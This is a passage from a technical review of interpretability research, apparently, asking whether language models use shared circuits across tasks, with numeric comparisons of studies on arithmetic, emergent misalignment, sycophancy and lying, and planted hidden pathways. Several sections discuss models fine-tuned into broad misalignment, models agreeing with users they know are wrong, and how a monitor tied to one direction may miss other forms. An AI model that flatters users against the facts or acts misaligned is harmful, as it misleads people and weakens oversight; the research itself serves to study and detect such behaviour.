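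The good fit is unlikely to come from the method's flexibility, even though a rotation of 22 dimensions has 231 adjustable angles. Random rotations failed, and the fitted ones worked on new problems. Chaining a rotation between text and images with one between addition and subtraction also worked almost as well (79.9 percent) as fitting the combined change directly (80.7 percent).

The shared geometry could still have come from the digits the model was about to print. Juan and colleagues therefore separated each subspace into nine directions that affect the choice of digit and 13 that have no direct effect on the output. When two numbers had the same first digit, swapping their values in those 13 directions didn't change that digit but changed the next one to match the swapped-in number in 77.6 percent of cases. The 13 directions therefore store the number for later use. The researchers found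 the same series of results in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

This is good evidence that numbers keep the same structure and causal role across text, images and operations. It is weaker evidence for a single shared mechanism, because Juan and colleagues did not try to identify which heads and neurons write or read the subspaces. If text and image numbers lie along different directions, later components must respond to both, and they could do so with the same neurons or different ones.

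A single network can learn such unaligned representations. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to do arithmetic with 113 numbers in two artificial languages with no shared tokens. When the network learned only modular addition, the answers in both languages lay in nearly the same low-dimensional subspace, but the directions for the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine of only 0.015.

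Riemenschneider and Frank explain that addition does not determine which number in one language corresponds to which in the other. Multiplying every number by 5, for example, preserves all sums, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). There are 12,656 relabellings of this kind. Adding a task in which the model picks the larger of two numbers rules out all but the correct one, and when the researchers did this, the average cosine rose to 0.843. Repeating addition as a second task would not remove any ambiguity. So a low cosine between corresponding values can arise because nothing in training made the model align them.

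Sharing a component doesn't require sharing a direction either. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the signals that determine where each attention head in GPT-2 Small attends. The model had to complete sentences such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". One head copies the correct name to the output whichever name comes first, but the signals it receives in the two name orders have a negative cosine similarity.

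In the Jack and Kelly sentence, earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Still, the same reader evidently takes part in two somewhat different computations. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) also reports that some of the heads most important for both sycophancy and lying wrote in dissimilar directions on the two tasks, with cosines for individual heads as low as −0.27.

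### Do nearly orthogonal vectors imply separate kinds of misalignment?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A draft analysis posted on an online forum argued from the angles between steering vectors that emergent misalignment has several independent mechanisms. The vectors came from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

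| Vectors compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two medical models from different research groups | 0.85 |
| Risky financial advice and risky sports advice | 0.75 |
| Profanity and malicious behaviour | 0.41 |
| Medical models and the profanity or malicious models | −0.24 to −0.08 |

The angle between the average medical vector and the average of the profanity and malicious vectors was 100 degrees. The draft concludes that medical advice, encouragement of risk and hostile personas are three independent failures.

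Noise can lower a cosine, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because two groups obtained similar medical vectors. The vectors do seem to differ, but it is less clear whether they measure misalignment. According to the draft, each vector is the difference between a model's activations on harmful and neutral prompts, so it may mainly reflect how that model represents harmful requests. A vector computed from misaligned and well-behaved answers to the same prompts would measure misalignment more directly. The vectors also came from slightly different layers in different models, which could lower the cosines even if the models shared a mechanism.

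The draft's steering results are evidence against independent mechanisms. Adding the profanity and malicious vectors to the medical, finance and sports models produced 57 to 64 percent of the expected increase in misalignment, although the directions were nearly perpendicular. Adding the medical, finance and sports vectors to the profanity and malicious models produced only 12 to 15 percent. If the mechanisms were fully separate, neither set of vectors should have had much effect, unless the vectors damage the models in a general way. Vectors with low cosine similarity can also work through nearly the same circuit, as the refusal vectors did.

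As with the code-writing vectors, directions that are almost perpendicular at one layer can have similar effects at later layers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment with a small adapter, a set of added weights that made a model misaligned. The direction the adapter wrote had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference in means for misalignment, but by layer 40 the changes the two produced in the activations had a cosine of 0.42. The paper does not base its own argument on the 0.04, noting that even this value is 2.9 standard deviations above what random directions would give.

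Tracing components is a more direct way to look for shared mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three attention heads that ranked among the top five in medical, finance and sports models, although the forum analysis had put the medical model in a different group from the other two. The cosines from that analysis are a reason to test the groups separately and to expect that a monitor built on one vector may miss the others, but they don't establish how many mechanisms there are.

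## What did studies find when they looked for a shared circuit directly?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 ranked attention heads separately for each task, prompt format or model, and compared the rankings. All four found more overlap than expected by chance, ranging from a fifth of the top heads to almost nine tenths. But the studies ranked heads by different measures, so these figures are not comparable.

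### Sycophancy and judging facts

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (April 2026) examines whether language models detect a user's mistake when they agree with it. It tests twelve open-weight models from five labs, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, the user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other task, called "factual lying" in the paper, the model must say whether a statement is true or false.

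Both tasks compare prompts that contain a wrong answer with prompts that contain a right one. The model doesn't have to give in to the user on the first task or lie on the second, so both contrasts mainly capture how it responds to a wrong answer in the prompt.

The study scores each head by how differently it writes to the residual stream in the two cases. At the last token of the prompt, the score is

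w = |W_O (v_wrong − v_right)|,

where v_wrong and v_right are the head's average outputs for the two kinds of prompt, and W_O is the matrix that projects them into the residual stream. A high score means that the head writes something different when the answer is wrong. It does not show that any later component uses the difference.

In a model with N heads, the study takes the top K heads for each task, where K is √N rounded up. If the two lists were unrelated, each head on one list would have a K/N chance of being on the other, so the lists would share about K²/N heads, or roughly one.

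| Model | Heads | Length of each list | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 |

Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40 and 87 percent of their heads, with a median of 67 percent. Under the hypergeometric distribution, the probability of each overlap occurring between random lists was below 0.001.

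That test is too easy to pass if the heads that respond to wrong answers are concentrated in a few layers. The study therefore ran a stricter test on eight models, shuffling heads only within their own layers, and the overlap was still significant at p < 0.0001. A rough calculation for Qwen2.5-72B shows why this restriction makes little difference. The shared heads lie in 30 of the model's 80 layers. If both lists lay entirely within those layers, they would share 2.7 heads by chance instead of one, still far below the observed 48.

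Some heads may also write strongly whenever two sets of prompts differ in any way. When the study replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with one that did not involve correctness, the lists still shared five of 15 heads. Five is therefore a fairer baseline than one for the 13 shared heads. This higher baseline also weakens the study's result for instructed lying, in which the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood, because instructed lying and sycophancy shared only six of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, however, they shared 74 percent.

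The rankings are stable when the questions change. In Llama-3.3-70B, the sycophancy lists from two trivia datasets shared 61 of 72 heads, and the factual lists shared 57. Within the first dataset, the sycophancy and factual lists shared 51. By this measure, the two tasks overlap almost as much as two datasets for the same task. The model may use the same heads for different purposes, or the two tasks may be nearly the same.

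The study also compared what each head wrote on the two tasks. For the 20 most important heads, the average cosine was 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.43 and 0.56 in five other models. The full difference-in-means directions had cosines of 0.44 to 0.73, but the 95th percentile of the permutation baseline was between 0.30 and 0.50. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine of 0.44 only just exceeded the threshold of 0.38, though it would have far exceeded a threshold from an isotropic baseline.

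Heads can rank highly on two tasks without doing the same thing in both, so comparing the directions matters too. A third task compared agreeing and disagreeing with opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Some of the same heads ranked highly, but the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness. Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks had small effects on the opinion task, and these had opposite signs in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B.

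### What patching added

The study also patched one head at a time from prompts with a right answer into prompts with a wrong one, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. It measured how much each patch changed the model's preference between replies. When heads were ranked by this effect, the results were less uniform.

| Model | Shared when ranked by what heads write | Shared when ranked by patching |
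|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 of 19 | 11 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 of 32 | 3 of 15 |

The study presents this as a replication in all three models, which is generous for Llama-3.1-8B. Only three of the 15 most important heads for each task were also on the other task's list. That is about 14 times the 0.22 expected by chance. (The paper reports 2.8 times, apparently because it used the chance level for Gemma's 208 heads.) Noise is not an obvious explanation for the small overlap, because Llama had the most data, with 150 pairs of prompts compared with 30 for the other two. Across the three models, the patching scores correlated with the writing scores at only 0.41 to 0.61.

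The study then patched individual connections in Gemma-2-2B, both between heads and from heads to the output. The effects of 275 connections on the two tasks correlated at 0.993, and a similar analysis of Phi-4 gave at least 0.988. A few very strong connections can produce such correlations. If one of 275 connections had an effect of 100 on both tasks, and the other effects were unrelated across tasks with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation would be 0.97. This is a realistic concern because connections from shared heads in Gemma had, on average, 355 times as much effect on the factual task as other connections.

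Even so, the connections are the study's best evidence that the tasks share both the components that write the signal and those that read it, which is the third strength of "shared mechanism". For most of the other models, the evidence is mainly about which heads write the signal.

Patching heads one at a time required too much compute in the largest models, so the study patched all the shared heads together. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, this restored about 13 percent of the difference between the two kinds of run, while patching random heads restored less than 1 percent. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages did not cause the expected damage. The study attributes this to redundancy, with other components carrying the same signal. That is plausible, but most of the computation would then happen outside the shared heads, where the tasks could differ.

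### Does this conflict with poor probe transfer?

Ying and colleagues found that truth probes had an AUC of only about 0.6 on sycophantic lying in chat models. In the April study, probes trained on the sycophancy task had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the true-or-false task in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The results are compatible because the two studies define sycophancy differently. Ying and colleagues label each example by whether the model abandoned its original answer, and they take activations from the answer itself. The April study labels each example only by whether the user's answer is wrong, regardless of what the model then says, and takes activations from before the model answers.

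The April study's probe therefore has to detect a wrong answer in the prompt, which is almost exactly what the true-or-false task requires. A probe for sycophantic lying has to detect that the model is giving an answer it previously rejected. A model could represent wrong answers in prompts the same way on both tasks but represent its own insincere answers differently.

One of the April study's experiments supports this explanation. Training Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users reduced sycophancy from 28 to 2 percent but barely changed the transfer AUC, which went from 0.844 to 0.836. A probe that detects wrong answers in prompts should perform about the same after the model becomes less likely to accept them.

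*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* offers a different explanation for the discrepancy, which is that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up task-specific variation, while differences in means isolate what the tasks share. But its appendix describes the probes that transferred well as logistic regressions on residual stream activations, so the type of probe can't easily be the reason.

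### Three heads in three misaligned models

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, from October 2026, compares separate models instead of tasks. The researchers produced emergent misalignment in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by fine-tuning each on bad advice about a different subject: medicine, finance or extreme sports. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each model from 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned response.

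The researchers scored each head by running the original model on a prompt and replacing that head's output with the output of the same head in the fine-tuned model. The score was how much this increased the cosine similarity between the activation at layer 23 and the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models, and each pair of models had seven of their top ten heads in common.

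Two random lists of ten heads would share 0.27 heads on average. All the heads in the top fives lie in six layers, which contain 96 heads. If the top tens also came from those layers, chance alone would produce an overlap of about one head. The observed overlap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for the concentration in six layers.

It is less clear how much of the misalignment these heads account for. The first three rows below give increases in cosine similarity with the misalignment direction, and the last three give the share of responses that a judge model classified as misaligned.

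| Measurement | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fine-tuned model | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Original model with the five top heads patched in | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Original model with five random heads patched in | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Misaligned responses from the fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| After restoring the five top heads to the original | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
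| After restoring five random heads | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The change in cosine is small, and the top heads reproduce between a fifth and a half of it. The comparison used only one random set per model, so we can't tell how much random sets vary, and another set might have scored several times higher.

The test on generated responses is stronger because it used ten random sets per model, and the top heads reduced misalignment more than any of them. With ten sets, the permutation formula given earlier can't produce a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09, for a single model. But chance is unlikely to explain the same result in all three models. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each, so it gives less information about how widely the effect generalises.

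The researchers also transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured how much the target model preferred a misaligned response over an aligned one, on a scale where 0 is the effect of the original model's heads and 1 is the effect of the target model's own. Finance and sports heads were almost interchangeable, with scores of 0.98 and 1.04. Medical heads scored 0.59 in the finance model and 0.83 in the sports model, while heads from those models scored at least 1.10 in the medical one.

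This is better evidence than a list of matching heads because it tests whether the heads have similar effects. A useful control would be to transplant heads from a model fine-tuned on harmless advice, to see how much heads from any fine-tuned model recover. The researchers trained such a model but used it for other checks.

Two features of the design make shared heads more likely. The three models started from the same weights, so all three could have adapted a head that already influenced the original model's tone or persona. The medical model also wrote all the responses used to compute the directions. Three closely related models processing the same texts would probably have similar directions even if their misalignment worked differently, which makes similar heads more likely.

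The study therefore supports the idea that different fine-tunes of one model share a mechanism for one broad behaviour. It doesn't test whether a single model uses the same circuit for two tasks.

### Instructions and examples

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, also from April 2026, compares two prompt formats, instructions and worked examples, which Davidson and colleagues also studied. It covers 17 simple tasks, and its main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

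The researchers used the logit lens to find the ten words that each head's output most strongly promoted. A head counted as a lexical task head on a prompt if at least one of those words described the task, such as "city" or "capital". It counted as a lexical task head for a prompt format if it met that test on at least 10 percent of the prompts. On average, the two formats shared 73 percent of a task's lexical task heads.

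Both formats use the same word list, so heads that qualify in both will tend to have similar readable outputs. To test whether the outputs also have the same effect, the researchers averaged them separately over instruction prompts and example prompts. They then multiplied each average by various factors and patched it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Averages from both formats raised accuracy by similar amounts.

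The control used averages from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency. These averages had much less effect on naming capitals, even though related tasks share many lexical task heads. The later layers evidently respond to task-specific information in the heads' output, and they can use that information from either format.

There is also some evidence about the readers. Amplifying the lexical task heads made more of the "retrieval heads", which write the answer itself, favour the correct answer. This supports a claim of the third strength, but only for part of the mechanism. Patching the lexical task heads recovered between 10 and 90 percent of performance, depending on the task. Some effects also needed strong amplification. In one example, a model kept writing JavaScript with the "Python" heads at normal strength, but switched to Python when they were amplified to six times that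 strength.

Davidson and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, based partly on the low overlap mentioned above (four of the top 20 heads in the same Llama model). To rank the heads, they inserted each head's average output from informative prompts while the model processed an uninformative prompt, such as one with shuffled example answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased.

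They also scored the heads chosen with one format on the other.

| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Score on examples | Score on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Chosen with instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Davidson and colleagues found that instruction heads score higher on examples (0.0037) than example heads do on instructions (0.0019). They take this as evidence that the model makes some use of instruction heads on example prompts, and less use of example heads on instruction prompts. But the best heads generally have larger effects on examples. Instruction heads reach 25 percent of the example heads' score on examples, and example heads reach 28 percent of the instruction heads' score on instructions, so the asymmetry disappears. It reverses in the other three models they tested this way. The four shared heads could account for much of the remaining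 effect in either direction.

Their other evidence for different representations is that adding both function vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding one. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

The two studies can both be right because they looked at different heads. The 2026 study found that its lexical task heads were largely separate from the top 20 function-vector heads. A model may therefore name the task using mostly the same heads across formats, while the heads that do something else to help produce the answer mostly differ. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a common representation that their method missed. Neither 73 percent nor 20 percent is an estimate of how much of the whole mechanism the formats share.

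### Could these designs have detected separate mechanisms?

In the toy model above, each task uses different heads to write the same signal and different neurons to read it. If the studied models had worked this way, all four designs might have found the separate heads, but each would have missed other kinds of separation.

| Comparison | Likely result if different heads wrote the signal | Separation it could miss |
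|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and facts | Little overlap beyond the five heads shared with an unrelated task | Different heads affect the answer, while the same heads write large signals that have little effect |
| Misaligned models | Different top fives and low transplant scores | Different changes in MLP layers, or in heads after layer 22 |
| Lexical task heads | Different heads that favour the same task words | Different heads whose outputs don't decode into task words |
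| Function vectors | Different top 20 heads | Different neurons that read the same vectors |

The function-vector design is also the most likely to miss real sharing, because it counts a head that ranks 15th on one format and 25th on the other as different. Unstable rankings could lower the overlap, just as noise lowers a cosine. Instability is probably not the main reason for the low overlap, at least on the instruction side, because changing the length of the instructions or the type of uninformative prompt had little effect on which heads ranked highest.

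None of the four rankings includes MLP layers, where the toy model's separate readers are. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* ablated 16 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B. Ablating some of the late ones strongly affected whether the model agreed with the user but only slightly changed the shared heads' output. The study didn't repeat this on the factual task, so those layers could still process the two tasks differently.

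A more direct check is to remove the shared heads and measure the effect on both tasks, which only the sycophancy study did. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent, but accuracy on true-or-false questions only went from 69 to 70 percent. In Qwen3-8B, true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50 percent, which is chance on a balanced set, so it had little room to fall.

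The study concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. But in the toy model, separate circuits also lead to damage on one task and not the other. Patching showed that the same heads can affect Gemma's answers on the factual task, so other components can probably perform the heads' function there. If so, the factual task has a backup that the sycophancy task lacks, and the two mechanisms are at most partly the same.

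## Which tests give stronger evidence of a shared mechanism?

The table lists five tests that give stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar probe directions do, roughly from weakest to strongest. The later tests rule out more alternative explanations, but two tasks can pass a later test and still fail an earlier one, so one strong result doesn't make the other tests unnecessary.

| Test | Control | Result against sharing | Known failure |
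|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the direction to its writers | The same attribution for an unrelated contrast | Different components write the signal on each task | A component can write a signal that nothing reads |
| Compare each task's most important components | Random components from the same layers, and an unrelated task's components | No more overlap than the controls have | Different searches find different circuits for the same task |
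| Ablate one task's components and test the other task | An unrelated task, and random components from the same layers | Only the first task suffers | Backups hide sharing, and general damage imitates it |
| Patch an intermediate value from one task into the other | Patches with the same value, a wrong value or a random direction | The predicted new answer does not appear, although patching within a task works | A learned direction can act through a pathway the model does not normally use |
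| Trace the value to its readers | The same patch into other components in those layers | Different components respond, or they respond in opposite ways | Testing one reader at a time misses readers that work together |

### Which components write the direction?

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a difference-in-means direction is a sum too. Let δ be the direction at some layer, and let δ_c be the difference between component c's mean outputs for the two classes. Then δ is the sum of δ_c over all earlier components, plus the difference in the embeddings. Component c's share of the direction is

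(δ_c · δ) / |δ|²,

and the shares add up to 1 (a short derivation). A researcher can compute the shares on each task and correlate them. In the toy model with two circuits, head 1 has a share of 1 on task A and 0 on task B, and head 2 has the reverse. The test therefore exposes separate writers behind a cosine of 1.

The researcher should compare this correlation with the one for an unrelated contrast, as the sycophancy study did for its heads. Shares can also mislead when components cancel. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers often write partly opposite vectors, so two layers could have shares of 5 and −4.5 but together contribute only 0.5.

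### How much do the components overlap?

To test for overlap, a researcher ranks components on each task by how much patching or ablating them changes the answer, then counts how many rank near the top on both. A layer-matched baseline, like the within-layer shuffle of heads described above, redraws each task's top components at random, keeping the same number of each type from each layer.

This baseline doesn't account for components that matter on almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, from five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 percent of attention heads and MLP layers with the highest estimated effects, then kept those selected for at least half of the prompts.

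The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either. With one estimation method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. When Li and Subramani used two estimation methods on the same task, the index was only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers and three of them attention heads. One of these heads sent almost eight times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt.

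Merullo and colleagues found that the colour and sentence circuits had 78 percent of their heads in common. Li and Subramani point out that this and other studies of circuit reuse don't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs, which is a fair criticism of the overlap figure. But Merullo and colleagues also adjusted the colour circuit as the sentence circuit predicted, and general-purpose components would not explain why this raised accuracy so much.

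Low overlap is no more reliable as evidence of separate mechanisms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task: choosing the person who receives an object in a sentence about two people. They penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones, and tested it with all edges outside it set to zero. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges across the two. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1 and 11.0 percent.

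Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits and no indispensable components. Their evidence for many circuits is good, but several of their results suggest that the circuits have an important core in common:

- The model has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The two circuits share twice as many, despite the penalty.
- Removing the first circuit leaves 93 percent of the second circuit's edges in place, along with the rest of the network. Accuracy still falls to 46 percent, about the level of guessing. Either the shared edges matter to both circuits or the additional edges interfere.
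- After 20 searches, only 11 edges were in every circuit, but those 11 chose the right name more than 90 percent of the time on their own.

Chen and colleagues also found three edges that reached 86.7 percent accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. Ablating one edge at a time would therefore have missed all three. This is odd because the edges form a chain, so removing one should already disable it. When all three edges were excluded, the researchers could still find accurate circuits for each of two sentence templates, but none above 80 percent accuracy for both together.

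Makou and colleagues got different copying circuits even when they repeated the extraction on the same group of tokens, so a difference between two tasks' circuits is evidence of separate mechanisms only if it exceeds this variation. A better test is to run each circuit on the other task's prompts, as they did across groups of tokens. To check that their tests could detect a real separation, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests found differences in both the structure and function of the circuits.

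### Does ablating one task's components damage the other?

A researcher can use task A to identify important components, ablate them, and measure how much performance drops on new prompts from task A, task B and an unrelated task. If only A and B share the mechanism, performance should drop on both but little on the unrelated task.

Li and Subramani's results show why the unrelated task is essential. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with their second estimation method. Someone who studied only two of the six tasks could have mistaken general damage for a shared mechanism. A floor effect may partly explain the small gap, because setting many MLP layers to zero could ruin performance on every task and leave no room for differences.

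When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the circuits separated tasks better, with the gap rising to 29.4 points with the first method and 26.8 with the second. But they described individual prompts poorly. Only about 4 percent of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78 to 89 percent of components.

Ablating the components that belonged to only one circuit in each pair usually damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

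*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes a real effect from a task-specific one. Huang chose the five heads in GPT-2 Small whose ablation most impaired the model's copying of a word from earlier in the prompt. On new prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 layer-matched sets of heads had as large an effect.

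But the same ablations also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27. The difference of 0.14 between the drops for copying and sums was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.06 in a larger repeat (p = 0.27). The heads matter for copying, but there is no reliable evidence that their effect is specific to it. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test.

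Measuring only accuracy would have made the heads seem to affect copying alone, because GPT-2 Small got every sum wrong and ablation could not reduce its accuracy on addition. A task that the model can already do would be a better control. Huang also found an error in an existing ablation script. The script removed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads' contributions. None of the script's top five heads were in the corrected version's top five.

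If ablation causes no damage, that is weak evidence against sharing, because other components may compensate. Patching and ablation can disagree even without compensation, as Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Patching a component measures how much its contribution differs between two prompts, whereas ablating it measures how large the contribution is on one prompt.

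In an invented example, a model answers "yes" if the contributions of two heads add up to more than zero. Each head contributes −0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another. Patching either head from the second prompt into the first raises the total from −1 to 1 and changes the answer to "yes". Ablating either head leaves totals of −0.5 and 1.5 on the two prompts, so neither answer changes. Ablating one component at a time can therefore miss components that affect the answer, so researchers should also ablate candidate components in groups.

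### Does a patched value produce the predicted answer?

Researchers can take an intermediate value from a problem on task A, insert it into a problem on task B, and predict in advance which answer should follow. A specific new answer is harder to produce by accident than damage to performance, which can have many causes. Ideally, the predicted answer appears nowhere in the task A problem, so the patch can't simply copy it.

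*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports experiments that moved attention-head activations between problems in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most instructive case was clock-time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five heads hurt performance on the task, and a classifier could read task information from their outputs. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt tokens reversed 82 percent of the damage.

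Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. In a control, an activation from a subtraction problem raised it by 1.34. The head therefore carried general information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a transferred operation.

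None of the heads tested this way transferred a computation cleanly. The full test covered about eight of 15 combinations of model and task type, and Quirke does not claim that no transferable values exist. To check the method, Quirke added a known task vector to prompts that left the task open, which raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, so the method may be unable to override an instruction.

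*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) reports a positive result for transfer between numbers and letters. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the next or previous item in a cycle of 16 numbers or 16 letters. For the number 3, Shan subtracted the activation for "next" from the activation for "previous", then added the difference to the activation for the letter i when the prompt asked for the next letter. If the model represents the change from "next" to "previous" the same way for numbers and letters, its answer should move from j towards h.

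The patch moved the scores 55 percent of the way to the predicted answer, averaged over all items and both directions of transfer. Random directions of the same length moved them about 3 percent, but a difference from the wrong pair of operations moved them 29 percent, so about half of the effect was specific to the operation. Only one of 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations passed in both halves of the study, although the model did many of the tasks too poorly to allow a test.

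### Which components read the value?

In the last test, the researcher patches the value along the direction but lets only one later component receive it, while the others receive the original. Repeating this for each later component shows which ones read the direction in each task. The patch has to follow individual edges. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, instead of only the edges in the circuit, inflated its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With the extra edges, the signal could reach components outside the circuit.

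The first section introduced the signal that inhibition heads send to mover heads in GPT-2 Small. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used distributed alignment search (DAS), the optimisation method described above, to find a direction in the residual stream that carries this signal. Patching along it reversed the model's choice of name on 75 percent of prompts.

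The inhibition heads write to this direction, and most of it lies in the subspace that the mover heads can read. Patching only the part they can read still reversed the choice on 63 percent of prompts. This evidence comes from one task, so to show a shared mechanism, a researcher would need to find the same heads writing to and reading from the direction on a second task.

### The dormant-pathway problem

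Makelov and colleagues also found that patching along a learned direction can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, a small network can copy a number x using three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x) and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always zero.

Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5, as if this direction carried x. But the patch uses variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit. The third unit, which normally determines the output, doesn't change.

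They found a similar effect in one of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers. Patching along a learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47 percent, although patching the layer's whole activation did not reduce it. The reduction fell to 14 percent when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 XL, patching along learned directions changed which facts the model recalled, while patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

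In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling this an illusion and described it as a fact about the geometry of representations. (Geiger is also an author of the final version of the Makelov paper.) They considered the MLP direction a failure to find any relevant structure, because it reversed the choice of name on at most 4.2 percent of prompts. That objection is weaker for factual recall, where the learned directions did change the answers.

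They also showed that the check for disconnected parts can reject a correct direction. In the small network, the third unit carries x, yet only 20 percent of its effect remains after the check removes the part that the output ignores. A short derivation shows that the remaining part keeps the full effect if it is rescaled to length 1, but so does the remaining part of the misleading direction. The check therefore fails to single out the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

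Later research has treated the problem as one of unnatural activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions, including DAS, push activations outside their natural distribution. They call this harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. Whether a change is harmless can depend on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final answer could still invalidate a claim about an intermediate component.

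In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how well researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between a patched activation and its nearest natural neighbours was a poor way to identify these false successes. Its AUC on a pronoun task was only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

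Their own test restricts later neurons to the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer and measures how much of the effect disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the AUC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, and no variant of the test was reliable in every case.

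It is unclear how common the problem is in ordinary models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the signal in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons. They treat these as possible rather than confirmed cases of the problem.

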